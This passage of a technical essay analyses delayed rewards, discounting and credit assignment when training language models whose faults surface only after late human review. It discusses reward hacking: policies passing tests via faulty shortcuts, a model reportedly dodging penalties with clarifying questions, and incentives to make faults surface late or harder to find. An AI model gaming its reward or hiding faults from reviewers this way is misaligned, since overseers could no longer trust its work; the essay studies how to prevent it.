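The strongest of these bounds assume a finite list of situations and actions, and an algorithm that can adjust the policy in each situation separately. A language model's situations are texts, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion texts of just two tokens. An update that changes the model's behaviour after one text also changes it after many others. The estimator of Lancewicki and colleagues needs q(s), the probability of reaching a situation, which nobody can compute for a particular half-finished codebase. Their extension to an unlimited number of situations assumes that expected costs are linear in known features and that the learner has a simulator.

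Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantees are weak for long tasks. The delay term in Kulkarni and colleagues' bound for finite problems is also H³√D. With 100 decisions per episode and verdicts 10,000 episodes late, that term is 10⁸√K over K episodes. Total loss can't exceed 100K, so the bound is uninformative until K reaches a trillion. The known lower bound has H in place of H³, so the actual loss from delay could be far smaller.

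Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, come closer to covering neural networks. They allow any class of functions for predicting losses, provided that a regression procedure can learn it online with stable predictions. But their result applies to only one decision per task, and it requires verdicts to arrive in the same order as the actions. Reviews and bug reports don't arrive in order, because an obvious fault from this week can surface before a subtle one from last month.

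The most important assumption for oversight is that, in the episodic results, the delays are fixed before learning begins, so the policy cannot influence them. The proofs do not cover a policy that lengthens its own delays by shifting toward faults that take longer to surface. The theory still offers useful general lessons: updating during a delay can beat freezing the policy, total delay matters more than the longest delay, and a late result needs some adjustment for how the policy has changed.

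### When to trust a provisional reward

A provisional reward offers a way around the delay if it predicts the verdict well enough. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out when this is possible. In their model, a learner picks one of A actions and immediately sees a signal with S possible values, such as pass or fail. It learns the loss d rounds later, and the loss depends only on the signal. Over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret is of order

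√((A + min(S, d)) T) if the link from signal to loss is fixed

√((A + d) T) if the link may change arbitrarily

The second rate is the same as for a learner with no signal. With 10 actions, a pass-or-fail signal and a delay of 10,000 rounds, regret is about 3.5√T if the link is fixed and 100√T if it isn't.

For each value of the signal, the algorithm behind the better rate keeps the losses that have arrived so far. It waits until it has at least d of them, then uses their average, shifted slightly in the optimistic direction, as an immediate stand-in for the loss of any new action with that signal. For example, if 90% of earlier passes turned out to be sound, a new pass would immediately earn a reward of about 0.9.

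Reinforcement learning can break this scheme in two ways. Every pass earns the same 0.9, whether the model worked carefully or took a shortcut, so training on the average can't make the policy prefer careful work among the passes. The policy can also change the link that the average depends on. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and Jackson and colleagues found that it began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. An average computed before such a shift would have been wrong afterward.

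*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a more optimistic result, that training is robust to erroneous rewards. It compares language models trained on the judgements of different verifiers, which decide whether a response meets each of a list of criteria. A separate "golden" verifier then scores the trained models on new prompts. However, the study does not identify which errors cause which outcomes. The golden verifier also judges only the response itself, while late oversight is mostly needed for faults that no reader of the response would notice at the time.

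Whether to train on a provisional reward or leave it out can therefore depend on the type of task. Engineers can use random audits to track how often work that passes the tests is actually sound, separately for each type of task and, where they can identify it, each method. Where that share stays steady month to month, the provisional reward is probably safe to use in its averaged form. Where it falls, the policy may be learning to pass the tests without doing sound work, and it would be better to train on other tasks and wait for the verdict. Finer categories increase the regret bound, in which S is the number of categories, and require more verdicts because each category needs its own supply.

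### Retroactive Advantage Correction

Raj proposes to train on the provisional reward in all cases and correct it when the verdict arrives. The method, Retroactive Advantage Correction, puts each trajectory with an outstanding verdict in a queue. When the verdict comes after Δ updates, it computes a correction and adds it to an advantage in the next update:

δ = w(Δ) · α · min(1, π_now / π_old) · (r_late − r_prov)

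The last factor is the late reward minus the provisional reward. For the software task it is 0 − 1 = −1, because the provisional pass gave the work an undeserved reward of 1. The capped importance ratio comes from V-trace, an established off-policy method, and α is an overall gain, normally 1. The age weight, w(Δ) = e^(−Δ/1000), reduces the influence of old verdicts.

Raj chose this age weight for short delays. It is 0.975 after 25 updates but 0.12 after 2,100, so the software verdict would lose 88% of its weight before any other adjustment. Raj's main theorem accounts for this loss by giving the expected sum of all corrections as a fraction of the full difference between late and provisional rewards. The fraction reaches 1 only if the gain offsets the age weights. With a constant delay of 2,100 updates, the gain would have to be about 8.2, which simply cancels the age weight.

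The main test used a toy problem with three situations and two actions in each. The provisional reward was the true reward plus random noise, and two slower channels gave the true reward after an average of 25 updates. Raj measured bias as the distance between the resulting policy and the best one. Compared with training on the provisional reward alone, the method reduced this bias 47.9-fold with no extra running time. Waiting for every verdict reduced it 27.1-fold and took 26 times as long.

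The correction clearly saves time, but its apparent advantage in accuracy is doubtful. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (20.9 to 151.3 for the correction, 20.3 to 98.7 for waiting). When Raj removed the age weight, the reduction was 27.1-fold, the same as for waiting. At the delays tested, the age weight lies between 0.95 and 0.995, so it shrinks a correct verdict by at most 5%. It is hard to see why that should nearly halve the remaining error, especially since the theorem treats an uncompensated age weight as a source of bias.

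The benefit also falls as the problem grows, from an average 17.9-fold reduction across five random versions of the toy problem to a 4.65-fold reduction with 20 situations and eight actions. The shape of the delay distribution made little difference. Five distributions with an average delay of about 20 updates all gave reductions of 9.3- to 9.5-fold. In all these tests, Raj fixed the importance ratio at 1, as if the policy had not changed during the delay, so the results show the effect of a late reward without any staleness.

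The checks with larger models involved no training either. An 8-billion-parameter model answered 500 prompts, and two reward models of about 7 and 8 billion parameters scored the answers. The provisional scores came from a randomly initialised scoring layer and the late ones from a trained reward model. With zero delay, the corrected advantages necessarily matched the late ones exactly, because adding r_late − r_prov to r_prov gives r_late. With a constant delay of five steps, the correction reduced the error in the advantages by a factor of 1.38. With two kinds of random delay, the factors were 1.02 and 0.96, which amounts to no improvement. The correction did bring the direction of the advantages closer to that of the true ones, raising the cosine similarity from −0.22 to between 0.58 and 0.73.

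#### Which action gets the correction

Raj states that the correction enters the next update and "never modifies a previously committed gradient". The next update, however, normally contains new trajectories. The main formula uses the same index for old and new samples, so it leaves open which action receives the correction. The formula for the test on 500 answers is explicit:

A_corrected(t) = A_prov(t) + Σ w(Δₛ) (r_late(s) − r_prov(s)), summed over all s with s + Δₛ = t

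Sample t receives the corrections for earlier samples s whose verdicts have just come in. Taken literally, this means a verdict on the software task would change the advantage of whatever task the model is working on three weeks later, and decision 12 would receive no correction.

In the basic policy gradient, such a correction has no effect on average. The current policy chooses its new actions without reference to the old verdict, so δ is the same whichever action it takes, and the expected contribution is

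Σₐ π(a | s) · δ · ∇ log π(a | s) = δ · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = δ · ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so raising or lowering every action's advantage by the same amount cannot make any action more likely relative to another and adds only noise. Raj's theorem is about the sum of the corrections, which can be exactly right even if every correction goes to the wrong action.

This would also explain the results on the 500 answers. The answer scored five steps earlier has no particular connection with the current one, so its correction can account only for the average gap between the two reward scales. Removing that gap could improve the overall direction of the advantages without making individual advantages much more accurate. In a toy problem with six combinations of situation and action, each combination soon recurs, so a correction stored under it can still reach the right action, but the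 exact situation of decision 12 will almost certainly never recur.

To fix this, the trainer puts the old action back into the batch. When the verdict arrives, it loads the stored context of decision 12, computes the gradient of the log-probability of the original response under the current weights, and multiplies that gradient by δ. This requires the full record from the day of the task and an extra pass through the model for each late verdict.

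#### Why the correction shrinks as the policy moves

Raj's theorem assumes that the capped importance ratio averages 1. A number that can never exceed 1 averages 1 only if it always equals 1, so the assumption fails as soon as the policy makes some of its old actions less likely. Raj gives the actual average over the old policy's actions:

Σₐ π_old(a) · min(1, π_now(a) / π_old(a)) = Σₐ min(π_old(a), π_now(a)) = 1 − TV

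TV is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others. If the old policy chose between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the current policy chooses with 0.5 and 0.5, the distance is 0.4 and the ratio averages 0.6. Raj derives a limit on total variation, but it compares the corrected and uncorrected policies at the same update, so it does not restrict how far the policy moves over 2,100 updates. If the distance reached 0.9 in that time, the ratio would average 0.1, and after applying the age weight, only about 1% of the correction would remain.

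Some of this shrinkage is appropriate. If the policy has largely abandoned an action, a verdict on it should matter less. The cap does its harm with actions that have become more common, because their exact ratio is above 1. This can be seen by adding up the two parts of the training signal for an action a, assuming that the trainer puts old actions back into the batch and leaves out the age weight:

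π_now · r_prov + π_old · (π_now / π_old) · (r_late − r_prov) = π_now · r_late

The first term comes from today's tasks, which receive the provisional reward. The second comes from tasks the old policy did, whose verdicts have just arrived. The main reason to train on a provisional reward and correct it later is that, with the exact ratio, the provisional reward cancels out and the policy learns from the verdict alone, provided that the action has the same consequences as before.

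Suppose a shortcut passes the tests but always leaves a fault, and the model's use of it doubles every week. Three weeks ago the model took the shortcut in 10 tasks a day, and today it does so in 80. Today's training contains 80 undeserved rewards of 1 and 10 corrections of −1 for the earlier tasks. The exact ratio is 8, which makes the corrections worth −80 and brings the total to zero, the right total for work that deserves no reward. With the ratio capped at 1, the corrections are worth only −10, and training still favours the shortcut by 70. A higher cap would fix this, but each of the 10 verdicts, including any errors, would then count eight times.

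## Discounting: how much of a late reward reaches an early action

When the verdict on the software task arrives, the trainer has to turn it into a number for each of the 100 decisions. Algorithms with a discount factor, γ, base that number on the discounted return, which from step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 1, every later reward counts in full. For smaller values, the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. Schulman and colleagues describe discounting as roughly equivalent to dropping any effect far beyond this horizon.

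### Why people discount

One reason to discount is to reduce variance. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 rewards, one per step, each with independent noise of variance 1. The undiscounted return from the first step then has a variance of 1,000. With γ = 0.99 the variance is about 50, because discounting shrinks distant rewards and their noise. Schulman and colleagues discount only for this purpose. They aim to maximize the undiscounted total and use γ to reduce variance in the gradient estimate. In simulated two-legged walking they got the best results with γ between 0.99 and 0.995, an effective horizon of one to two seconds in episodes of up to 20 seconds. Such a short horizon probably does little harm in walking, where a fall tends to follow soon after the bad step.

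Another reason to discount is that it helps algorithms converge. Many algorithms estimate the value of a situation by repeatedly replacing it with the next reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next situation. Pignatelli and colleagues note that this operation is a γ-contraction, which means that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce the largest error to at most 1% of its original size. With γ = 1, this guarantee fails for tasks that may never end. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a paper on delayed rewards, shows that a modified form of the guarantee holds if every attempt eventually finishes.

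Discounting can also represent uncertainty about the future. If there is a 1% chance at each step that someone will cancel the task, a reward 88 steps away has a 41% chance of arriving, and discounting with γ = 0.99 gives it the same weight.

These reasons for discounting are weak when the reward is a verdict on a finished task. The verdict is a single number, so discounting shrinks its signal and its noise for decision 12 by the same factor. The task has ended, so its rewards have a finite sum. Whether the verdict will arrive is also no longer in doubt.

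### The bias it brings

Schulman and colleagues point out that γ < 1 biases the policy gradient even if the value estimates are perfect. They consider bias worse than variance because more data reduces variance, while a biased algorithm can settle on a poor policy no matter how much data it has.

If every task has the same length and one reward at the end, discounting changes only how much each decision counts. The credit for decision 12 keeps the right sign but has 41% of its undiscounted weight, while the credit for decision 99 has 99%. All the decisions adjust the same parameters, so training corrects late mistakes more strongly than early ones.

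If the number of decisions in a task can vary, discounting can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose the model can finish a task in 100 decisions with an 80% chance of sound work, or spend 20 more decisions on checks and raise the chance to 95%. With γ = 0.99, the extra decisions multiply the reward by 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Leaving out the discount that both methods share, the quick method is worth 0.80 and the careful method is worth 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.78. Training would therefore favour the quick method, even though it produces four times as many faults.

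### Decisions or tokens

A discount factor means little until someone says what counts as a step.

| Discount | Effective horizon | Share of the verdict that reaches decision 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 per decision | 100 decisions | 41% |
| 0.999 per token | 1,000 tokens, or 5 decisions | About 2 parts in 100 million |
| 0.99995 per token | 20,000 tokens, or 100 decisions | 41% |

A discount factor of 0.999 per token discounts more steeply than 0.99 per decision, because each decision has 200 tokens and 0.999²⁰⁰ is 0.82. Over the 17,600 tokens after decision 12, it reduces a reward to almost nothing. The choice of step therefore matters as much as the choice of γ. The effect is larger in the simulated wholesale business described earlier, which runs for 90 mornings with 60 tool calls each. At 0.99 per morning, a choice on the first morning receives 41% of the final grade, but at 0.99 per tool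 call it receives less than one part in 10²³.

### Why 21 days need no discount

The wait for the reviewer does not increase the discount exponent, because the trainer attaches the verdict to the end of the stored trajectory. If the trainer treated the training run as one continuous stream, with 512 tasks per update, more than 100 million decisions would separate decision 12 from its verdict, and any discount factor in normal use would reduce the verdict's effect on that decision to practically zero.

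Discounting by calendar time would also give the policy an incentive to make its faults harder to find. If penalties were reduced by 3% for each day of delay, a fault found after five days would incur 86% of the full penalty, and one found after 90 days only 6%. Raj's age weight, which works like a discount of 0.999 per update, has a mild form of this problem. It is meant to allow for staleness, but staleness depends on how far the policy has moved, which the importance ratio measures directly. If a fault does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed, the penalty should be larger for late discoveries.

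### Two ways to carry a reward backwards

Algorithms that estimate values have two basic ways to pass a reward to earlier steps. Monte Carlo learning waits until the attempt ends and moves the estimate for each situation toward the return that actually followed. Temporal-difference learning moves each estimate toward the next reward plus the estimate for the next situation:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + η [rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

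Here η is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap that each update closes. Learning from another estimate in this way is called bootstrapping.

Take a chain of five situations that always occur in the same order, with a reward of 1 after the fifth. Let γ = 1 and η = 0.5, and start all the estimates at zero. The correct value is 1 everywhere. Temporal-difference learning, with an update after each step, produces these estimates:

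| After attempt | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 | Situation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.969 |

On the first attempt, only situation 5's estimate changes, because only situation 5 is next to the reward. On the second, situation 4's estimate moves halfway toward situation 5's estimate of 0.5. The reward's effect moves back one situation per attempt and reaches situation 1 on the fifth, raising its estimate by a thirty-second of the reward. Monte Carlo learning would raise all five estimates to 0.5 after the first attempt and to 0.969 after the fifth.

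Temporal-difference learning is more useful when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a decision leads to a familiar situation from which half of all attempts succeed. Monte Carlo learning evaluates the decision using only the single success or failure that follows. Temporal-difference learning uses the estimate of 0.5, which draws on every earlier visit, but this introduces bias for as long as the estimate is wrong.

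### What delay does to each method

Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that delay hurts both methods badly. For temporal-difference learning, they prove that the estimate i steps before the last one receives a first update of ηⁱ⁺¹ times the reward. In the chain above, situation 1 is four steps before the last, so its first update is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, times the reward. They conclude that the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay.

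The theorem proves less than that, because it covers only the first update. With the chain extended to the 89 decisions from decision 12 to the end of the task, the first update to decision 12 is about 10⁻²⁷, but later ones are much larger, and the estimate reaches half its correct value after 177 attempts. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that a learner on a fixed path does better, citing a "superquadratic" slowdown for that case, and make the exponential claim for learners whose paths vary at random. Their experiments on small problems support that claim. In one, an agent on a grid could defuse a bomb for a large delayed reward or run away for small immediate ones. As the delay grew, a standard temporal-difference method took exponentially longer to learn relative to their own method, which moves the reward to earlier steps.

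Their result for Monte Carlo learning is about how many estimates become noisier. Randomness in a late reward adds variance to the estimate for every earlier situation that can lead to it. If each situation has three possible predecessors, the randomness affects three estimates one step back, nine two steps back, and so on. The number of affected estimates grows exponentially at first, then linearly once the randomness has reached nearly every situation at a given step. Their statement that the number "can grow exponentially" therefore holds only for short delays. In the grid problem, with delays of 5 to 30 steps, the number of high-variance estimates did grow exponentially.

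Language models largely avoid this explosion. Each situation is the whole text so far, so it has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token, and the growth factor is 1. The variance of a pass-or-fail verdict also does not grow with distance, since it can never exceed 0.25.

The policy gradient adds up a term for every action, so its variance can grow with the number of actions. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that with one bounded reward at the end, an upper bound on this variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. Standard bounds for rewards that accumulate along the way grow with the cube of that number. A task ten times as long would raise the first bound tenfold and the second a thousandfold. A single late reward is therefore easier to learn from than much of the older theory implies.

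### Generalized advantage estimation

Schulman and colleagues' generalized advantage estimation lets engineers choose a point between the two methods. It uses a critic, a second network that learns to predict the return from each situation. At every step, the temporal-difference error measures how much the critic's prediction changed, allowing for any reward:

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The advantage estimate is a weighted sum of this error and the later ones:

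Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, only the change right after the action counts, as in temporal-difference learning. At λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel out, leaving the actual return minus V(sₜ), as in Monte Carlo learning.

How well a small λ works depends on the critic. Suppose γ = 1 and the model makes a mistake at decision 12 of 100. If a good critic immediately lowers its prediction from 0.9 to 0.4, then at λ = 0 the decision gets an advantage of −0.5, however far it is from the end. If the critic doesn't detect the mistake and predicts 0.9 until the verdict of 0 arrives, the only error is −0.9, at the last step. With λ = 0.95 per decision, the last decision receives all of that error, whether or not it was at fault, and decision 12 receives 1.1%. With λ = 1, all 100 decisions receive −0.9, which is crude but does penalise decision 12.

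Using γ < 1 causes bias even when the critic is accurate, whereas λ < 1 does so only when the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues suggest that this is why the best λ in their experiments was much lower than the best γ.

### What language-model training uses

Recent work on language models mostly sets γ = 1, because a response has an end and usually one reward, and with an ordinary discount per token almost none of that reward would reach the early tokens. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, call this setting common practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, also uses it.

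Researchers agree less on λ. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) reports good results from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used PPO with λ = 1. *TPPO* (2026) also uses λ = 1 in its main experiments. The older default of 0.95 came from robot simulators and video games, where rewards build up over an episode and variance is high. With λ = 0.95, only 0.6% of the final reward reaches an action 100 tokens earlier.

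Yuan and colleagues found that PPO with this default failed on long mathematical reasoning. They blamed the decay of the reward and a critic that started out badly biased. Their remedy was to train the critic before the policy and to give the two separate values of λ. The critic uses λ = 1, so the final reward reaches all its predictions undiminished, while the policy can use a lower value. On problems from a mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

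| λ for the policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

The best-performing value, 0.99, leaves only 0.004% of the reward after 1,000 tokens. The training signal for early tokens must therefore have come almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions. Relying on the critic this much is worthwhile if it has been trained on enough outcomes to predict them well.

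A fixed λ still treats responses of different lengths differently. With λ = 0.99, the final reward has a weight of about 37% at the first token of a 100-token answer. At the first token of a 10,000-token answer its weight is practically zero, and the advantage depends almost wholly on the critic. *VAPO* makes λ depend on the length L:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The final reward then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first token, whatever the length. Wei and colleagues put this weight at about 0.0045% for α = 0.1, 14% for α = 0.5 and 51% for α = 1.5. For the software task, α = 0.5 gives λ = 0.9999, and about 17% of the final error would reach decision 12 directly. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) compared the options in one setup. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but performance on held-out problems then fell sharply. Setting λ = 1 avoided the fall but slowed learning.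 The length-dependent version with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise.

### When verdicts are few

Slow reviews mean small batches of verdicts, which might seem to favour a critic. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely a batch's gradient points in the right direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect, as

c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of trajectories in the batch, ν measures the noise, and c is the agreement that would remain with unlimited data. In a hypothetical example, a critic-based method has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and an unbiased method has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 trajectories, the critic-based method scores 0.57 and the unbiased one 0.30. With 10,000, they score 0.80 and 0.95. Their scores are equal at 1,500 trajectories.

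Results from more than 1,200 training runs are broadly consistent with this. In mathematics, once batches reached 1,024 trajectories, GRPO, which has no critic, outperformed a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic but only matched versions that relied on it less. On computer-terminal tasks of up to 64 turns, GRPO needed batches of 2,048 trajectories, the largest size tested, to match PPO, although each of those settings was run only once.

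Applying this directly to late oversight would be risky, because the critics in these experiments had privileged information. In mathematics they were given the reference answer and a solution, and nobody has the equivalent for a fault that takes three weeks to find. A critic also has to learn from verdicts. If most of its training data consists of provisional test results, it will predict whether work passes the tests, and it would not detect the problem at decision 12. Until a critic has learned from enough late verdicts to predict them, a λ at or near 1 is safer for the correction, despite the extra noise.

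### The case for discounting

Discounting is useful for making language models concise. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. This factor applies to the answer as a whole, so it penalizes length without giving early tokens less credit than late ones. With γ = 0.999, for example, a correct answer earns 0.82 after 200 reasoning tokens and 0.61 after 500.

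Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies and γ close enough to 1, the best policy under this reward has the highest achievable success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful answers. Consistent with this, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems became 22% shorter in their experiments, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On harder problems, its answers shortened by a similar amount and accuracy went from 64.8% to 64.6%. In a separate test, lowering γ too far reduced accuracy.

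"Success" in this proof means whatever the reward measures. If the reward is a provisional pass, a check that prevents only faults that surface later adds tokens without adding passes, so even a very mild discount would teach the model to skip it. This kind of length penalty is safer when the reward already reflects the faults that matter.

### Undiscounted and average reward

For a task with an end, the simplest alternative is the undiscounted sum, which treats early and late decisions alike. When the work has no end, as when an agent maintains a codebase indefinitely, that sum may be infinite. The usual alternative is then to maximise the average reward per step over the long run.

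If maintenance lowers reward by 1 now and raises it by 2 after 200 steps, an agent discounting at γ = 0.99 values the later gain at only 0.27 and would never do the maintenance. An agent that maximises average reward would, because each repetition gains 1 overall. But a single disaster with a finite penalty doesn't change the average over an unlimited future, which is a serious weakness for oversight because reviewers may be looking for exactly this kind of one-off fault. If engineers can divide the work into tasks that end, the undiscounted sum of rewards over each task avoids both problems.

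## Variance: finding which actions earned the verdict

Without discounting, the verdict on the software task reaches all 100 decisions at full strength, but the trainer can't tell from a single verdict which decisions earned it, because all of them influenced it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for language-model agents, found this problem in both training and evaluation. A single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and researchers respond by building signals for individual steps.

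### How many verdicts it takes

Suppose the verdict is a grade to which 100 decisions contribute equally and independently. Each decision then explains 1% of the variance in the grade, so its correlation with the grade is √0.01 = 0.1. To detect a correlation r, a team needs about this many judged trajectories:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For r = 0.1, n is about 780. Since n grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions, a task with 1,000 decisions would need an n of about 7,850.

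That many trajectories are needed to test one decision chosen in advance. A team that tested all 100 decisions would expect five false alarms even if none of them mattered. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the team would need about 1,860 trajectories.

Automatic checks easily produce this many results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 trajectories per update and got through 780 in less than two minutes. Ten reviewers who each judge two trajectories a day would need 39 working days, or nearly eight weeks. At 100 updates a day, the policy would go through more than 5,000 updates before they finished.

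A training algorithm is limited by the same signal-to-noise ratio, even though it doesn't run significance tests. After 20 verdicts, the estimated effect of a decision in this example has the wrong sign about a third of the time.

Effects are harder to detect when all choices contribute equally than when one has a large effect. If a shortcut lowers the chance of sound work from 90% to 40%, for example, about 14 verdicts on each option are enough to detect it. But the calculation also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the same decision comes up in every trajectory. Exact situations rarely recur, so a trainer can learn only about kinds of decisions, and needs some way to recognise that two decisions are of the same kind.

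### Baselines and group comparisons

The cheapest way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline b, the reward that was likely anyway:

A = R − b

Subtracting b from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged if b does not depend on the action, but it can greatly reduce the noise. When 90% of tasks end in sound work, the mean square of the raw rewards is 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 from each reward reduces the mean square to 0.09, so the noise in the gradient falls roughly tenfold. At a success rate of 50%, subtracting 0.5 only halves the noise.

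GRPO's group average is a baseline of this kind. It adjusts for the difficulty of the task, but it is the same for every step of an attempt, so it doesn't help separate decision 12 from the other 99. It also gives no signal when all the attempts in a group get the same verdict, so the model learns nothing from those slow reviews. With eight attempts per group and a 90% success rate, this happens 43% of the time.

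A finer comparison is possible when several attempts pass through the same situation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with a limit of 50 steps. It combines two advantages:

A = (1 − λ) · A_attempt + λ · A_step

A_attempt compares whole attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, and A_step compares steps at which the agent saw the same observation. The weight λ is higher where the model's response was more surprising than its average response in that attempt. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the following success rates:

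| Credit used in training | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| Whole attempts only | 85.9% |
| Steps only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.1% |
| Mixture that varies by step | 96.9% |
| The same varying weights, shuffled among steps | 88.5% |

The shuffle is a useful control because it keeps the same weights and changes only which step gets each one. The drop of 8.3 points suggests that much of the benefit comes from crediting the right steps. Smaller differences in the table are weaker evidence, because the study trained one model per setting and reported its best checkpoint.

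### Learning to predict the verdict

A critic, or value model, gives each step its own baseline. If its predictions were perfect, a single trajectory would be enough to show what decision 12 contributed. But the critic learns from the same slow verdicts, so it helps by pooling them across tasks. If a pattern led to faults in 50 earlier tasks, the critic can lower its prediction when the pattern appears in the 51st.

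RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, turns such predictions into rewards. A recurrent network g learns from completed attempts to predict the final return after every step, and each step receives the change in the prediction:

rₜ = g(first t steps) − g(first t − 1 steps)

Suppose the prediction is 0.9 until decision 12, when it falls to 0.4, and it stays there until the verdict of 0 arrives. RUDDER assigns rewards of 0.9 at the first step, −0.5 at decision 12 and −0.4 as a final correction. These add up to 0, the same as the verdict. Because each attempt's total reward is unchanged, so is the best policy, even if the predictions are poor. With perfect predictions, the expected future reward after each step is zero, so the trainer can evaluate an action by averaging its immediate rewards.

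Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO on 52 Atari games. The combination learned faster than PPO alone in 32 games and slower in 20, and its final scores were higher in 29 and lower in 23. The overall advantage was small, but the gains were most prominent in games with long delays, such as Bowling.

RUDDER has several weaknesses. If the prediction drifts from 0.9 to 0.8 and back for no reason, one harmless decision gets a penalty and another gets a reward. RUDDER can also miss the cause of a result when later information is enough to predict it, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. In the software task, a failing test at decision 80 might be enough to predict the fault. The network might never learn to recognise the mistake at decision 12, and the blame would fall on the decision to run the test. To counter this, Arjona-Medina's team feeds the network the differences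 between successive steps, so that later inputs don't carry a summary of earlier ones. A language model's transcript often repeats earlier information, which would make this less effective. The network also has trouble with very long sequences. For Atari, the team trained it on chunks of 500 frames, whereas the software task has 20,000 tokens.

Value models have a further problem when one reward covers several steps. Han, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, studied simulated robots that receive a reward only once every 15 to 20 steps, equal to the sum of what those steps earned. An ordinary value model sees only the current state and action, but the reward also depends on the steps before them. The model therefore credits the current action with whatever earlier actions usually earned. If the training data come from many old versions of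 the policy, that usual amount may be wrong for the current one. To fix this, Han and colleagues split the value in two:

Q = H(history since the last reward) + C(current state, current action)

H does not depend on the current action, so it drops out of the policy gradient along with its noise. A regulariser keeps H close to the reward received, because otherwise H could absorb credit that belongs to the current action. In experiments, the gradient varied less than when one recurrent network estimated the whole value. The method still worked when rewards arrived up to 60 steps apart, and with a reward every 20 steps it came close to an algorithm that received one at every step. It also learned much faster than RUDDER, but part of that gap may be because RUDDER ran on PPO, which cannot reuse old data as this method does.

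Their analysis assumes that if one continuation is better than another after some history, it is better after every history of the same length. This assumption fails in software work, where a careful recheck at decision 60 is worth doing only if an earlier decision left a fault. A language model with the full text in its context avoids part of the problem, because its current state already contains the history. The problem returns if the context holds only a short window of recent steps.

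### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed hindsight credit assignment in 2019. Instead of predicting the verdict from the action, it starts with the outcome and measures how much more common the action is among attempts that ended that way:

ρ = h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

π is the policy's usual probability of the action, and h is the probability of the same action among attempts with that outcome. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s).

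Suppose the model takes a shortcut at decision 12 one time in ten. From that decision, 10% of all attempts end in a fault, but 60% of those with the shortcut do. For a faulty verdict, the ratio of the shortcut's fault rate to the overall fault rate is 0.6/0.1 = 6, so the shortcut appears in 60% of faulty attempts but 10% of all attempts. An action with no effect on the outcome has a ratio of 1.

The hard part is estimating h when each action is a text of 200 tokens. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the language model itself. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and recomputes how probable each action was, averaging over its tokens. It then divides this by the average for the attempt:

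ρₜ = h(aₜ) / (average of h over all steps of the attempt)

HCAPO limits the ratio to a set range, multiplies the reward by the limited ratio, and adds the normalised result to GRPO's advantage. The extra pass through the model takes about 8.3% of the training time.

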